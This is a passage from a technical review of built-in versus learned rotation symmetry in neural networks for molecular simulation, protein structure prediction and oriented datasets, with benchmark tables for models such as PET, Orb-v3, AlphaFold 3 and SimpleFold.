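An exponent can also depend on the data. Keane and colleagues chose training structures in ten different ways, and within each architecture the largest exponent was 1.6 to 2 times the smallest. In the molecular study, the exponents for data differed by a factor of 2.4 between the unconstrained network and eSEN. The choice of data can't explain this larger difference, because all four networks trained on the same molecules, but the exact values may not carry over to other datasets. An exponent also depends on which error researchers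 measure, since energy errors fell faster than force errors in all of Keane and colleagues' comparisons.

Creed and colleagues write that whether to build in equivariance or learn it is still debated, and that scaling laws for these networks are comparatively unexplored. A direct test would be to train PET and eSEN at several sizes on the same molecules and compare their losses at equal compute.

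## Molecular simulation with a symmetry that is only learned

A molecular simulation computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by a short time step, and repeats. A typical step is half a femtosecond, so one nanosecond takes two million steps. Speed therefore matters as much as accuracy, and is the main reason some developers don't build rotation symmetry into their networks. But a network that has only learned the symmetry makes small equivariance errors, which alter the atoms' positions and so the network's input at each following step.

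### Why developers drop the constraint

*The Importance of Being Scalable* (Qu and Krishnapriyan, 2024) argues that built-in constraints slow networks down and will eventually stop them from improving with scale. Tensor products use graphics processors less efficiently than ordinary transformers' attention layers do. Built-in symmetry also limits designers to operations that preserve it. Qu and Krishnapriyan call their version of Sutton's argument a "sweet lesson", because cheaper training lets more research groups take part.

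They tested part of the argument on the equivariant network EquiformerV2. Higher feature orders had seemed to make it more accurate, but they also added weights. When versions with orders up to 2 or 4 were given as many weights as the version with orders up to 6, many had similar errors. Even a version with only order-0 features did about as well once it received invariant numbers describing the directions of an atom's neighbours. Those inputs preserved the rotational symmetry, so the test shows only that a network can do without high-order features, not without the symmetry itself.

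Some symmetries are much easier to learn than others. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* estimates how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need, assuming that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å. The most important neighbours lie within about 4 Å. A sphere of that radius has an area of about 201 Å², so covering it in patches of 0.1 by 0.1 Å takes about 20,000 orientations. Learning rotations this way is feasible because large datasets contain many similar arrangements in different orientations. Learning that the order of 30 neighbours doesn't matter would take 30!, or about 3 × 10³², copies. Networks that chemists call unconstrained therefore usually still have the symmetries for shifts and reordering built in.

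### EScAIP, Orb-v3 and PET

Qu and Krishnapriyan's network, EScAIP, uses inputs that rotations leave unchanged and breaks the symmetry only when it predicts the directions of the forces. There, it multiplies the x, y and z coordinates of each neighbour's direction by separate numbers instead of a single one, which made it more accurate.

One test of whether EScAIP had learned the symmetry compared the forces it predicted for rotated structures with its predictions for the original structures, rotated the same way. The cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of forces point the same way, was between 0.21 and 0.29 before training and between 0.998 and 0.9999 after. The lowest value after training, 0.9981, corresponds to an angle of about 3.5 degrees, or a difference of about 6% of the force, so the learned symmetry is good but far from exact.

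On the Open Catalyst 2020 dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, EScAIP with 146 million weights had a force error of 13.2 meV/Å. The best EquiformerV2 network, with 153 million weights, had an error of 13.8 meV/Å. EScAIP processed 75 structures per second, compared with 8 for EquiformerV2, and needed about a quarter of the memory.

*Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty called equigrad to the training of some of its networks. Equigrad penalises the square of dE/dθ, the rate at which the predicted energy E changes as the input rotates by a small angle θ. The software already computes derivatives of the energy to obtain the forces, so the penalty adds no extra computation. Equigrad reduced the variation in predicted energy across rotations about fivefold.

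The fastest Orb-v3 network predicts forces directly and considers at most 20 neighbours per atom. Excluding the time to find neighbours, it made 217 predictions per second for 1,000 atoms, compared with 21 for the equivariant network MACE. The Orb-v3 network's error score for thermal conductivity, where 0 is perfect, was 0.67, compared with 0.41 for MACE. A version that uses all neighbours and computes forces by differentiating an energy scored 0.21, but made 28 predictions per second.

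The Point Edge Transformer (PET) runs an ordinary transformer on each atom's neighbours, using their raw relative coordinates, and learns rotational symmetry through data augmentation. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found that its median equivariance error was 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces. For forces, this is about 10% of the squared error, so by the theorem on group averaging, averaging over all rotations would reduce the total error by only about 5%.

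Augmentation did not work for every target. Domina and colleagues trained PET on an artificial quantity that changes sign in a mirror image, and it began to learn only after about 120 epochs. On a property of the electron density with order 8, it learned nothing in 2,000 epochs and predicted values close to zero. Adding angular patterns up to order 4 or 8 to the inputs solved the problem, but patterns up to order 2 did not. PET still had no built-in symmetry, so the improvement came from the angular detail.

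### How a small error becomes a torque

Suppose an isolated molecule turns by a small angle θ about an axis n. An atom at position r_i moves by θ(n × r_i), so the energy changes at the rate

dE/dθ = −Σ F_i · (n × r_i) = −n · Σ r_i × F_i = −n · τ,

where F_i is the force on atom i and τ is the total torque. If the energy is invariant, the left side is zero for every axis, so there is no torque and the molecule's angular momentum stays constant. If the predicted energy depends slightly on orientation, the molecule feels a torque that has no physical cause. For an isolated molecule, equigrad penalises exactly this spurious torque.

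A false dependence of energy on orientation also makes some orientations too common. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement falls by a factor of exp(ΔE/kT) when its energy rises by ΔE. At room temperature kT is about 26 meV, so an error of 2.7 meV in the energy difference between two orientations makes one about 11% more common than the other.

Force errors accumulate quickly if they always point the same way. A constant error changes an atom's velocity in proportion to the number of steps. Random errors partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps, that effect is typically a thousand times smaller than the effect of a constant error of the same size.

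### Water with and without averaging

Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, looked for these effects in simulations of water. They trained PET on 1,593 structures of bulk water, giving each structure a new random orientation in every epoch. They then simulated a single molecule and a liquid of 512 molecules, and relaxed ice crystals to a nearby energy minimum. They compared the plain network with group averages over 36 rotations and reflections.

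The table gives the average difference between the plain network and a finer average over 150 rotations and reflections.

| Structures | Symmetry error in forces (meV/Å) | Symmetry error in total energy (meV) |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 64 molecules each | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Simulated liquid, 512 molecules | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Simulated single molecule | 12.0 | 2.7 |

On the test set, the network's force error relative to quantum calculations was 17 meV/Å, more than eight times the symmetry error. The symmetry error was largest for the single molecule, because the training data contained only bulk water.

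The single molecule showed the expected faults. In a vacuum, the direction of its angular momentum slowly turned, although it should have stayed fixed. The molecule was also slightly more likely to be in some orientations than others. Averaging greatly slowed the turning and reduced the orientation bias to the level of statistical noise.

In the liquid, the molecules had almost no preferred direction even without averaging. Averaging did not measurably change their spacing, their relative orientations, or how fast they moved and turned. The ice test was stricter, because the nine crystals differed in energy by only about 0.3 meV per molecule. The symmetry error in these differences was about 0.02 meV, too small to matter.

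The symmetry error changes slowly during a simulation, so Langer and colleagues applied the average only at every tenth step, which reduces the computation from 36 to roughly 4.6 times that of the plain network. Another method needs even less computation, with only one run per step. It rotates the whole system randomly before each prediction, which converts a persistent bias into random noise. The noise disturbs the energy slightly, but a gentle thermostat, an algorithm that keeps the temperature steady, held the atoms within 0.2 degrees of the target.

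These tests cover one architecture and one substance, and Langer and colleagues warn that no amount of testing can rule out rare arrangements of atoms for which the model's predictions are grossly wrong.

### Crystals and software that expect exact symmetry

Small errors can have large effects when a structure is in unstable equilibrium. In one crystal form of titanium, symmetry makes all the forces cancel, although other forms have lower energy. An equivariant network leaves the crystal in this form. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, PET's residual errors disturbed this equilibrium, and the crystal relaxed into a different structure. Averaging over rotations delayed the change but did not prevent it.

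Leaving an unstable form can be useful in a search for stable materials, but it is a problem for programs that expect the original symmetry. After PET relaxed about 257,000 crystals, a symmetry detector found the initial symmetry in 70% of the results at a tolerance of 0.01 Å and in 88% at 0.1 Å. Most of the losses at the stricter tolerance were therefore small distortions.

Rhodes and colleagues found a similar problem with Phonopy, a program that calculates crystal vibrations. To save time, Phonopy can use a crystal's symmetry to skip some calculations. This shortcut raised the thermal conductivity error of an Orb-v3 network from 0.22 to 0.87. With equigrad the error rose only from 0.23 to 0.37, and for MACE it stayed at 0.41. Users can turn the shortcut off, but the calculation then takes longer.

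### Energy conservation is a separate property

Forces can be equivariant without coming from an energy. Suppose the force on a particle at (x, y) is (−y, x). Rotating the particle's position about the origin rotates the force by the same angle, so the force is equivariant to rotations. But the force always pushes counterclockwise, and each counterclockwise trip around a circle of radius 1 adds 2π units of energy. No energy function can produce this force, because the particle would have to return to its starting point with a different potential energy.

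A network can therefore have either property without the other:

| | Forces derived from an energy | Forces predicted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation symmetry built in | NequIP, MACE | EquiformerV2 |
| Rotation symmetry learned | PET in the water tests, conservative Orb-v3 | EScAIP, direct Orb-v3 |

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, explain that data augmentation cannot teach energy conservation, because no transformation of the input expresses it. Conservation is a condition on the derivatives of the forces, which requires that moving one atom affect the force on a second exactly as moving the second affects the force on the first. A training penalty could cover all pairs of atoms, but computing it would take up to three extra evaluations per atom.

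If the predicted forces do not conserve energy, a simulation that should have constant energy can heat up, and a search for the lowest energy can fail to converge. Bigi and colleagues consider these faults harder to monitor and correct than broken rotation symmetry. However, predicting forces directly is two to three times faster than deriving them from an energy, so the group recommends training on direct forces first and then fine-tuning with derived forces. A simulation can also use direct forces at most steps and regularly correct them with derived ones.

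Predicting forces directly also explains part of the speedup people attribute to dropping the symmetry. Among the Orb-v3 networks that use all neighbours, the direct version made 125 predictions per second and the conservative one 28, although neither has rotation symmetry built in. The comparison between EScAIP and EquiformerV2 avoids this problem because both predict forces directly.

### Accuracy in 2026

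Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for materials, tests whether networks can identify stable crystals among about 257,000 hypothetical ones. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result, penalises both missed stable crystals and false alarms. The table gives leading open models' results from the June 2026 revision of *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*.

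| Network | Rotation symmetry | F1 score | Thermal conductivity error | Error in relaxed structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | Learned, then averaged | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| eSEN | Built in | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| MatRIS | Built in | 0.921 | 0.218 | 0.060 |
| NequIP | Built in | 0.906 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| SevenNet | Built in | 0.906 | 0.192 | 0.062 |

PET matched the best equivariant network at finding stable crystals and was slightly better at predicting thermal conductivity. Without averaging, its error in relaxed structures rose to 0.070, but its thermal conductivity error did not change. PET has 730 million weights, while the largest NequIP model has 32 million, so the scores do not show which design uses its weights more efficiently.

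The F1 scores may also depend more on the data than on the networks. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, increased NequIP's training set from about 10.5 million to 113 million structures, but its predictions of stability barely improved. Most of the new structures were distorted versions of crystals already in the dataset, so they added little chemical variety. The reference calculations also treat some metals inconsistently. Networks with other architectures had similar patterns of error across the elements, which suggests that the data limit all of them.

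On SPICE, a dataset of small molecules and protein fragments, the most accurate model has changed several times. For one group of molecules, the force error was 14.8 meV/Å for the equivariant MACE, 5.9 for EScAIP, 4.2 for the equivariant eSEN and 3.5 for PET. PET had the lowest energy errors in all seven groups and the lowest force errors in five. It trained for three times as many epochs as eSEN, though probably with about the same compute.

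### Faster tensor products

Recent software has weakened the argument that equivariant networks are too slow. Kavanagh and colleagues sped up the training of NequIP and its relative Allegro by a factor of 5 to 10 by compiling the networks, using better routines for tensor products and doing some arithmetic at lower precision. Training on more than 100 million structures now takes 100 to 750 GPU-hours. Their largest NequIP model matched eSEN's overall benchmark score and ran simulations about ten times as fast. EScAIP was faster than EquiformerV2 by about the same factor, so better code and different settings within an equivariant design can increase speed as much as dropping the symmetry.

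Trained networks can also run faster without retraining. In *Train for Accuracy, Execute at Scale*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) sped up existing MACE models by computing each neighbour's contribution when needed, adding it to the total and discarding it, instead of storing all contributions at once. Simulations ran 3.1 to 5.0 times faster than with the previous optimised software. The largest system that fitted on one graphics processor grew from 24,565 atoms to 11.24 million. In the 2025 tests of Orb-v3, MACE had run out of memory at 100,000 atoms, while the fastest Orb-v3 network completed the calculation in under half a second.

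Tensor products are still the most computationally demanding part of equivariant networks. *BranchIP* (Zichi, Harari and colleagues, 2026) trained the Allegro network to skip them for pairs of atoms that need less detail. The decision to skip depends only on invariant features, and a pair's contribution fades smoothly to zero before the network drops it. The network therefore keeps its exact symmetry and conserves energy. It ran up to 2.4 times faster and used up to 2.6 times less memory, with a small loss of accuracy.

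PET offered a better combination of speed and accuracy than eSEN, MACE and EScAIP on SPICE. That comparison did not include NequIP with its new tensor-product routines, so it is unclear whether learned symmetry still has a speed advantage.

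## Protein structure from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is the best-known leading system to drop a symmetry that was built into its predecessor, AlphaFold 2. Both predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of units called residues, each made from one amino acid. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports results from CASP14, a 2020 contest in predicting unpublished structures. AlphaFold 2's median error along the chain was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method and a carbon atom's width of about 1.4 Å.

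Before DeepMind published the details, Dauparas and Fuchs (2020) wrote in *AlphaFold 2 & Equivariance* that an equivariant structure module had probably contributed to this success. The module was equivariant, but the published experiments suggested that AlphaFold 2 hardly needed it.

### A local frame for each residue

AlphaFold 2 has two main stages. The first, called the trunk, computes features for each residue and each pair of residues from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. The second, the structure module, places the residues in space.

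The structure module gives each residue i a frame, which is a local set of coordinate axes with position t_i and rotation R_i. All frames start at the origin with the same orientation, and the module moves them into place over several rounds.

In each round, the residues exchange information through invariant point attention. The network computes query points and key points for every residue, with coordinates in that residue's own frame. A point with local coordinates q in frame i lies at R_i q + t_i in space. The squared distance between a query point q of residue i and a key point k of residue j is therefore

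‖(R_i q + t_i) − (R_j k + t_j)‖².

If we rotate the whole protein by Q and then shift it by u, R_i becomes QR_i and t_i becomes Qt_i + u. The local coordinates q and k stay the same, so the difference between the two points becomes

(QR_i q + Qt_i + u) − (QR_j k + Qt_j + u) = Q[(R_i q + t_i) − (R_j k + t_j)].

The shift cancels, and a rotation doesn't change the length of an arrow, so the distance is invariant.

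In a two-dimensional example, residue 1 is at the origin with its axes unrotated, and residue 2 is at (3, 0) with its axes rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. A query point at (1, 0) in the first frame lies at (1, 0) in space, and a key point at (1, 0) in the second frame lies at (3, 1). Their squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5. Rotating the whole protein 90 degrees anticlockwise about the origin moves the points to (0, 1) and (−1, 3), and their squared distance is still 5.

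The network subtracts a multiple of these squared distances from the score that determines how strongly one residue attends to another. AlQuraishi (2021), who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication, points out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that this term can only lower the score, which favours exchanges between nearby residues.

The information that residues exchange includes a third set of points. The network averages these in space and converts the average v to the receiving residue's frame, which gives R_i⁻¹(v − t_i). Rotating and shifting the protein leaves this unchanged too:

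(QR_i)⁻¹(Qv + u − Qt_i − u) = R_i⁻¹(v − t_i).

Each residue's features therefore stay invariant, and any ordinary layer can process them. The network uses these features to compute a rotation and translation for each residue in its local frame. The frame rotates with the protein, so the resulting movement does too, which makes the whole update equivariant. The method amounts to canonicalising each residue separately and needs no tensor products.

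### AlphaFold 2 without the equivariant module

Jumper and colleagues also ran ablations, training versions of AlphaFold 2 with individual components removed. According to AlQuraishi, removing invariant point attention barely changed the accuracy. The reduced version computed each residue's position and rotation directly from that residue's features, without any further calculation in three dimensions. Accuracy dropped considerably only when they also removed recycling, which feeds the network's output back into it up to three times.

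AlQuraishi called this possibly the biggest surprise in the paper, but still thought the equivariant module was valuable. AlQuraishi thought that removing recycling alone also did little harm. If so, eight layers of invariant point attention could replace several further passes through a trunk of 48 blocks. But a reader objected in the comments that the paper's chart showed a large drop without recycling, so this part of the argument is uncertain.

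The ablated network still used symmetry in its trunk and its training loss. The trunk's features describe the residues and their relations without placing the protein in any particular orientation. The loss ignores overall orientation because it lines up each predicted frame with the true one before comparing atom positions. The network could therefore produce each protein in any orientation without affecting the loss. The result shows that accurate prediction did not depend on equivariant calculations in the last stage.

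### Denoising atom coordinates

AlphaFold 3 predicts structures that combine proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. Frames designed for amino acids are awkward for such varied molecules. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) also report that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module only modestly affected accuracy. They replaced the module with a diffusion model.

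A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data. During training, the program adds noise of varying strength to the atom coordinates of a known structure, and the network learns to predict the true coordinates. It learns the molecule's large-scale arrangement from examples with strong noise and details such as bond lengths from examples with weak noise. To make a prediction, the program starts with pure noise, which the network removes in many steps. The trunk's features make the result specific to a particular molecule.

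AlphaFold 3's diffusion model works directly on x, y and z coordinates, without frames or equivariant layers. The program rotates and shifts the training structures at random, so the network learns to denoise them in any orientation. Abramson and colleagues found that the architecture needed "no invariance or equivariance" under rotations and shifts of the whole molecule, and they left both out for simplicity. They give no figures for an equivariant version.

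Mirror images need separate treatment, because amino acids have a fixed handedness and the mirror image of a protein is a different molecule. In AlphaFold 2, correct handedness came mainly from the part of the training loss that compares frames. Abramson and colleagues generate several structures with AlphaFold 3, partly to make sure that one has the right handedness.

AlphaFold 3 has no equivariant structure module, yet it was more accurate than the previous version of AlphaFold, even for single proteins. A leading system can therefore do without such a module. But AlphaFold 3 also has a different trunk that relies less on related sequences, a new training objective and a wider range of training data, including some structures predicted by the previous version. Because of these other changes, we can't tell from this comparison whether removing the module made the predictions better or worse.

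### Why generation may need less exact symmetry

Rotation does not change a sequence of residues, so a strictly equivariant function from sequences to structures could only output a structure that rotation does not change either, with every atom at the centre of rotation. The orientation therefore has to come from something other than the sequence, which is the starting frames in AlphaFold 2 and the random noise in AlphaFold 3.

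For a given molecule, let f(z) be the structure that a diffusion model generates from starting noise z. The usual Gaussian noise is equally likely in every orientation. If every denoising step is equivariant and any noise added along the way is rotated with z, then f(gz) = g f(z) for every rotation g, and the model generates all orientations equally often. Without exact equivariance, f(gz) may have a slightly different shape from f(z), or the model may generate some orientations more often than others. Neither is necessarily a mistake, because both shapes may be realistic and users can rotate a structure as they like. Orientation doesn't affect standard accuracy scores either, because they align the predicted and true structures before comparing them or use only distances within each structure.

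A network that predicts forces, by contrast, takes a molecule in a particular orientation as input, and only one set of forces is correct for that orientation. Any departure from equivariance is therefore an error, and in a simulation that error affects all later steps.

A diffusion model trained on randomly rotated structures still has to learn much of the symmetry. The denoiser with the smallest squared error predicts the average of the true structures that could have produced the noisy coordinates, weighted by their probabilities. Rotating the noisy coordinates rotates these structures without changing their probabilities, so the average rotates too. The best denoiser is therefore equivariant, and a network without built-in symmetry has to approximate it.

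### Molecular conformers

Small molecules allow a closer comparison, because researchers have trained both equivariant and unconstrained generators on the same data to generate a molecule's conformers, the low-energy shapes it can take, from its atoms and bonds. In *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023) did this with Molecular Conformer Fields (MCF), a diffusion model that uses a general-purpose transformer. The review *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology* (2024) describes AlphaFold 3's structure module as a denoising network of this type.

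The table gives results on 1,000 test molecules from GEOM-DRUGS, a collection of about 304,000 drug-like molecules. Two shapes match if the typical distance between corresponding atoms is less than 0.75 Å after alignment.

| Model | Known conformers matched by a generated one | Generated conformers that match a known one |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDiff | 42.1% | 24.9% |
| Torsional Diffusion | 72.7% | 55.2% |
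| MCF, 13 million weights | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| MCF, 64 million weights | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| MCF, 242 million weights | 84.7% | 66.8% |

GeoDiff is an equivariant diffusion model that generates atom positions. Torsional Diffusion generates only the angles of rotation about the molecule's bonds, and a separate program supplies the rest of the geometry. Both respect rotations, but their scores differ by about 30 percentage points, so the choice of what to generate matters a lot. MCF did better than both and improved with size. Wang and colleagues did not train an equivariant version of MCF with the same number of weights, so they did not test what equivariance would have added.

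The MCF paper tested whether the model relied on a usual orientation in the data, using a dataset of smaller molecules called GEOM-QM9. Applying the same rotation to all training conformers made little difference, but giving each conformer its own fixed rotation made the results worse. This suggests that the simulations used to produce the data had left the molecules in consistent orientations, and part of MCF's success may come from that consistency.

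Random rotations in every epoch removed this advantage. The network then matched slightly fewer of the known conformers, and a larger network made up most of the difference. This is better evidence that a generator can learn rotations, but needs extra capacity to do so.

On molecules with more than 100 atoms, much larger than most of the training examples, the smallest MCF network was slightly less accurate on average than Torsional Diffusion, while the largest was more accurate. This comparison covered only 77 of the 102 molecules, because the separate program Torsional Diffusion relies on could not supply the local geometry for the others.

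MCF's conformers were not always physically plausible. In a test on 100 molecules, its median error in the average energy of a molecule's conformers was 0.68 kcal/mol, compared with 0.22 for Torsional Diffusion. Its error in the lowest energy was smaller than Torsional Diffusion's, at 0.04 compared with 0.13. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that MCF generates some high-energy shapes that don't belong among a molecule's conformers. They also warn that it may perform worse when data is scarce or in molecular simulations.

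### SimpleFold

Apple researchers later applied a similar approach to proteins. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, trained transformers with between 100 million and 3 billion weights, using random rotations instead of equivariant layers. They used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It mixes a true structure x with noise ε,

x_t = t x + (1 − t)ε,

so the atoms move in straight lines from noise at t = 0 to the true structure at t = 1. The network learns to predict their velocity, x − ε. Rotating both x and ε rotates this velocity, so the training target is equivariant even though the network is not.

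The table compares the TM-scores of SimpleFold and several other models on two standard sets of proteins. The TM-score measures how similar two structures are in overall shape, and is 1 for a perfect match. Of the models with built-in symmetry, ESMFold is the closest comparison to SimpleFold, because both take their information about the sequence from a protein language model instead of a search for related proteins. ESMFlow is a version of ESMFold retrained for flow matching.

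| Model | CASP14, 70 proteins | CAMEO22, 183 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| ESMFold | 0.701 | 0.853 |
| ESMFlow | 0.627 | 0.818 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | 0.611 | 0.803 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.720 | 0.837 |

The largest SimpleFold model did slightly better than ESMFold on CASP14, the harder set, and slightly worse on CAMEO22. It did better than ESMFlow on both. AlphaFold 2 still did much better on CASP14, though it had the advantage of using related sequences.

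These results show that an unconstrained transformer can be competitive, but they don't isolate the effect of symmetry. Blopig's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* notes that SimpleFold drops two complex parts of AlphaFold 2 and is much faster, with a small loss of accuracy. SimpleFold leaves out invariant point attention, but it also leaves out the features for pairs of residues and the computationally intensive layers that keep those features consistent with one another, so its speed doesn't come only from dropping the symmetry.

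SimpleFold also benefited indirectly from systems with built-in symmetry, because nearly all of its training structures were predictions by AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold. The smaller models trained on about 2 million structures and the largest on about 8.7 million, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. The comparison doesn't show how well SimpleFold would have learned from the experimental structures alone, where built-in symmetry might help most.

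### Equivariant diffusion in Pearl

*Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025), a system for predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, brings back an equivariant diffusion module and combines it with a trunk similar to AlphaFold 3's, but it also uses data augmentation. Most of the team works for Genesis Molecular AI, which develops AI for drug discovery, and two members work for NVIDIA, which supplied the software library that speeds up the model. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results.

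The next table shows success rates on 702 protein structures from the public benchmark Runs N' Poses. A prediction is accurate if the small molecule's atoms are typically within 2 Å of their true positions, and valid if it also passes physical checks. Boltz-1x is an open-source model based on AlphaFold 3.

| Model | Accurate, one random sample | Accurate and valid, one random sample | Accurate and valid, best of five samples |
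|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 79.0% | 67.9% | 85.2% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 77.6% | 61.1% | 74.4% |
| Boltz-1x | 71.7% | 69.9% | 74.3% |

Pearl clearly leads when each model is scored on the best of five samples. With one sample, its lead over AlphaFold 3 in accuracy is no larger than the statistical uncertainty, and Boltz-1x has a slightly higher rate of predictions that are both accurate and valid. Choosing the best of five requires knowing the true structure. Dobles and colleagues found that the models' own confidence scores were no better than chance at identifying the best sample, so users can't yet get the full benefit of Pearl's larger lead.

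On 111 structures from Genesis's own drug programmes, 62.0% of Pearl's best-of-five predictions were accurate and valid, compared with 36.6% for Boltz-1x. Outsiders can't check this result because the structures are private. The comparison omits AlphaFold 3 because of its licence.

Dobles and colleagues only hypothesise that the equivariant module contributes significantly to Pearl's performance on unfamiliar molecules. They separately tested only the synthetic training data, which they generated with physics-based methods. A smaller version of Pearl became steadily more accurate as they added more of these structures, up to about 582,000. Pearl also uses a new training schedule and richer information from known structures, so comparing it with AlphaFold 3 doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, and neither does comparing AlphaFold 3 with its predecessor.

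## Datasets in which objects have a usual orientation

Some objects, such as coffee mugs, have a usual orientation, unlike proteins, which have no natural up or down. In data with a usual orientation, the true function may be asymmetric, or it may be symmetric while some orientations are far more common than others. If the function is asymmetric, every equivariant network has a minimum error above zero. If the function is symmetric and only the orientations are unevenly distributed, building in the symmetry can help or hurt.

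### When turning the input changes the answer

In *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, Romero and Lohit (2021) built an extreme case from handwritten 6s. They rotated each digit by a random angle and labelled it "six" if it was within 90 degrees of upright and "nine" otherwise. A network with full rotation symmetry scored 50%, no better than guessing, because it gave every rotated copy of a digit the same label.

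Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the lowest possible error in such cases. An invariant network gives everything in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the most common label, and it gets the rest wrong. Suppose that in some typeface a 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, and that 12% of the digits are 6s and 8% are 9s. The best invariant network labels them all 6 and misclassifies at least 8% of the digits, whatever its size or training time. When the target is a number, the best single prediction is the average over the orbit, and the minimum squared error is the variance. If an object and its rotated copy are equally common and have true values 1 and 3, the best prediction is 2 and the squared error is 1.

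Digit datasets differ in how much they break rotational symmetry. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) notes that 6s and 9s on photographed house numbers usually can't be told apart after rotation, unlike handwritten 6s and 9s. Lawrence and colleagues count the handwritten ones as distinct digits.

Wang and colleagues also use digits to show that one dataset can contain several cases. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0, so the symmetry is correct for it, but a 6 becomes a 9, so the symmetry is incorrect. A 4 becomes a shape that never occurs in the data. They call this last case extrinsic equivariance, because the symmetry only links real inputs to inputs the network will never receive. Coffee mugs that always stand upright are another example. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) argued that extrinsic equivariance may still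 help a network learn, but Wang and colleagues later showed that it can also do harm.

Imposing a symmetry can make a task much harder to learn, even when a symmetric rule would label every point correctly. For example, suppose two interleaved spirals of points lie one above the other. A network can separate them by height with a flat plane, but if it must ignore height, it has to learn the winding boundary between them. When Lawrence and colleagues trained a small network on these spirals, augmenting the data with vertical shifts lowered its accuracy.

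### A test for usual orientations

Researchers often don't know whether a dataset has preferred orientations, because the alignment may come from the software that produced it. Lawrence and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs no labels:

1. Split the dataset into two halves.
2. Rotate every example in one half at random and leave the other half alone.
3. Train a small network to tell which half an example comes from.
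4. Measure its accuracy on examples it has not trained on.

If all orientations are equally common, the network cannot detect rotation, so its accuracy stays at 50%. Its accuracy can be much higher if every object has the same orientation, but it cannot reach 100% for a finite group.

When a network must tell original upright digits from digits rotated by zero to three quarter turns at random, its best strategy is to call every upright digit original and every other digit rotated. This is right for all the original digits, but the random rotation leaves a digit upright one time in four, and the network gets those digits wrong. They make up ½ × ¼ = ⅛ of the examples, so accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. For a group with |G| members, the same argument gives a ceiling of 1 − 1/(2|G|), which approaches 100% as the group grows. If m of the r possible orientations are equally common in the original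 data and the others never occur, the ceiling is 1 − m/(2r).

| Data | Transformations | Accuracy of the test |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Quarter turns | 86.9% |
| ModelNet40, 12,311 computer models of objects | All rotations | 93.9% |
| QM9, about 133,000 small molecules | All rotations | 98.3% |
| QM7b, 7,211 small molecules | All rotations | 89.7% |
| Simulation of aspirin | All rotations | 97.9% |
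| Simulation of ethanol | All rotations | 79.8% |
| Open Catalyst 2020, molecules on surfaces | All rotations | 99.3% |
| Crystals written out as text | Reordering the atoms | 95% |

The ModelNet40 result is unsurprising because researchers commonly use a version whose shapes are already aligned. Molecules have no upright position, so their alignment must come from how people made the datasets. The program that generated the QM9 shapes has options for aligning molecules, and the catalyst surfaces all lie in the same plane. The crystal result may explain why an earlier group found that shuffling the order of the atoms during training made a language model worse at generating crystals. This order has no physical meaning, but the files follow a convention that the model can learn.

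A high score proves that preferred orientations exist, but they can also exist when the score is near 50%. The score was only 50% on the fully separated spirals, because a network can detect a shifted point only if it has already identified which spiral the point belongs to.

### Accuracy on the original test sets

Lawrence and colleagues then trained networks of similar size with and without augmentation, as well as equivariant networks, and tested them all on data in the usual orientation. A molecule's dipole moment is an arrow that describes how unevenly its charge is distributed.

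| Task | No augmentation | Augmentation in training | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| MNIST, accuracy | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| QM7b dipole arrow, error (0.001 atomic units) | 100 | 52 | 41 |
| QM9 dipole length, error (0.001 debye) | 275 | 245 | 131 |
| QM9 energy gap, error (meV) | 181 | 172 | 151 |
| QM9 heat capacity, error (0.001 cal/mol K) | 143 | 146 | 110 |

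On ModelNet40, augmentation lowered accuracy by 16 points, and the equivariant network did slightly worse still. The loss was smaller for a transformer with nearly six times as many weights, whose accuracy fell from 84.5% to 76.8%. Augmentation also raised the accuracy of the network in the table on randomly rotated shapes from 16.9% to 62.4%, a benefit that the original test set does not measure.

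The results for molecules were the opposite. QM9 is even more strongly aligned than ModelNet40, yet augmentation improved most of the predictions in the table and barely changed the rest. The equivariant network did best on all four molecular tasks. But for several total energies in QM9, its error was about twice that of the unaugmented network, though those errors varied widely between runs. We therefore cannot tell from a dataset's strong alignment whether using the symmetry will help.

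### When orientation predicts the label

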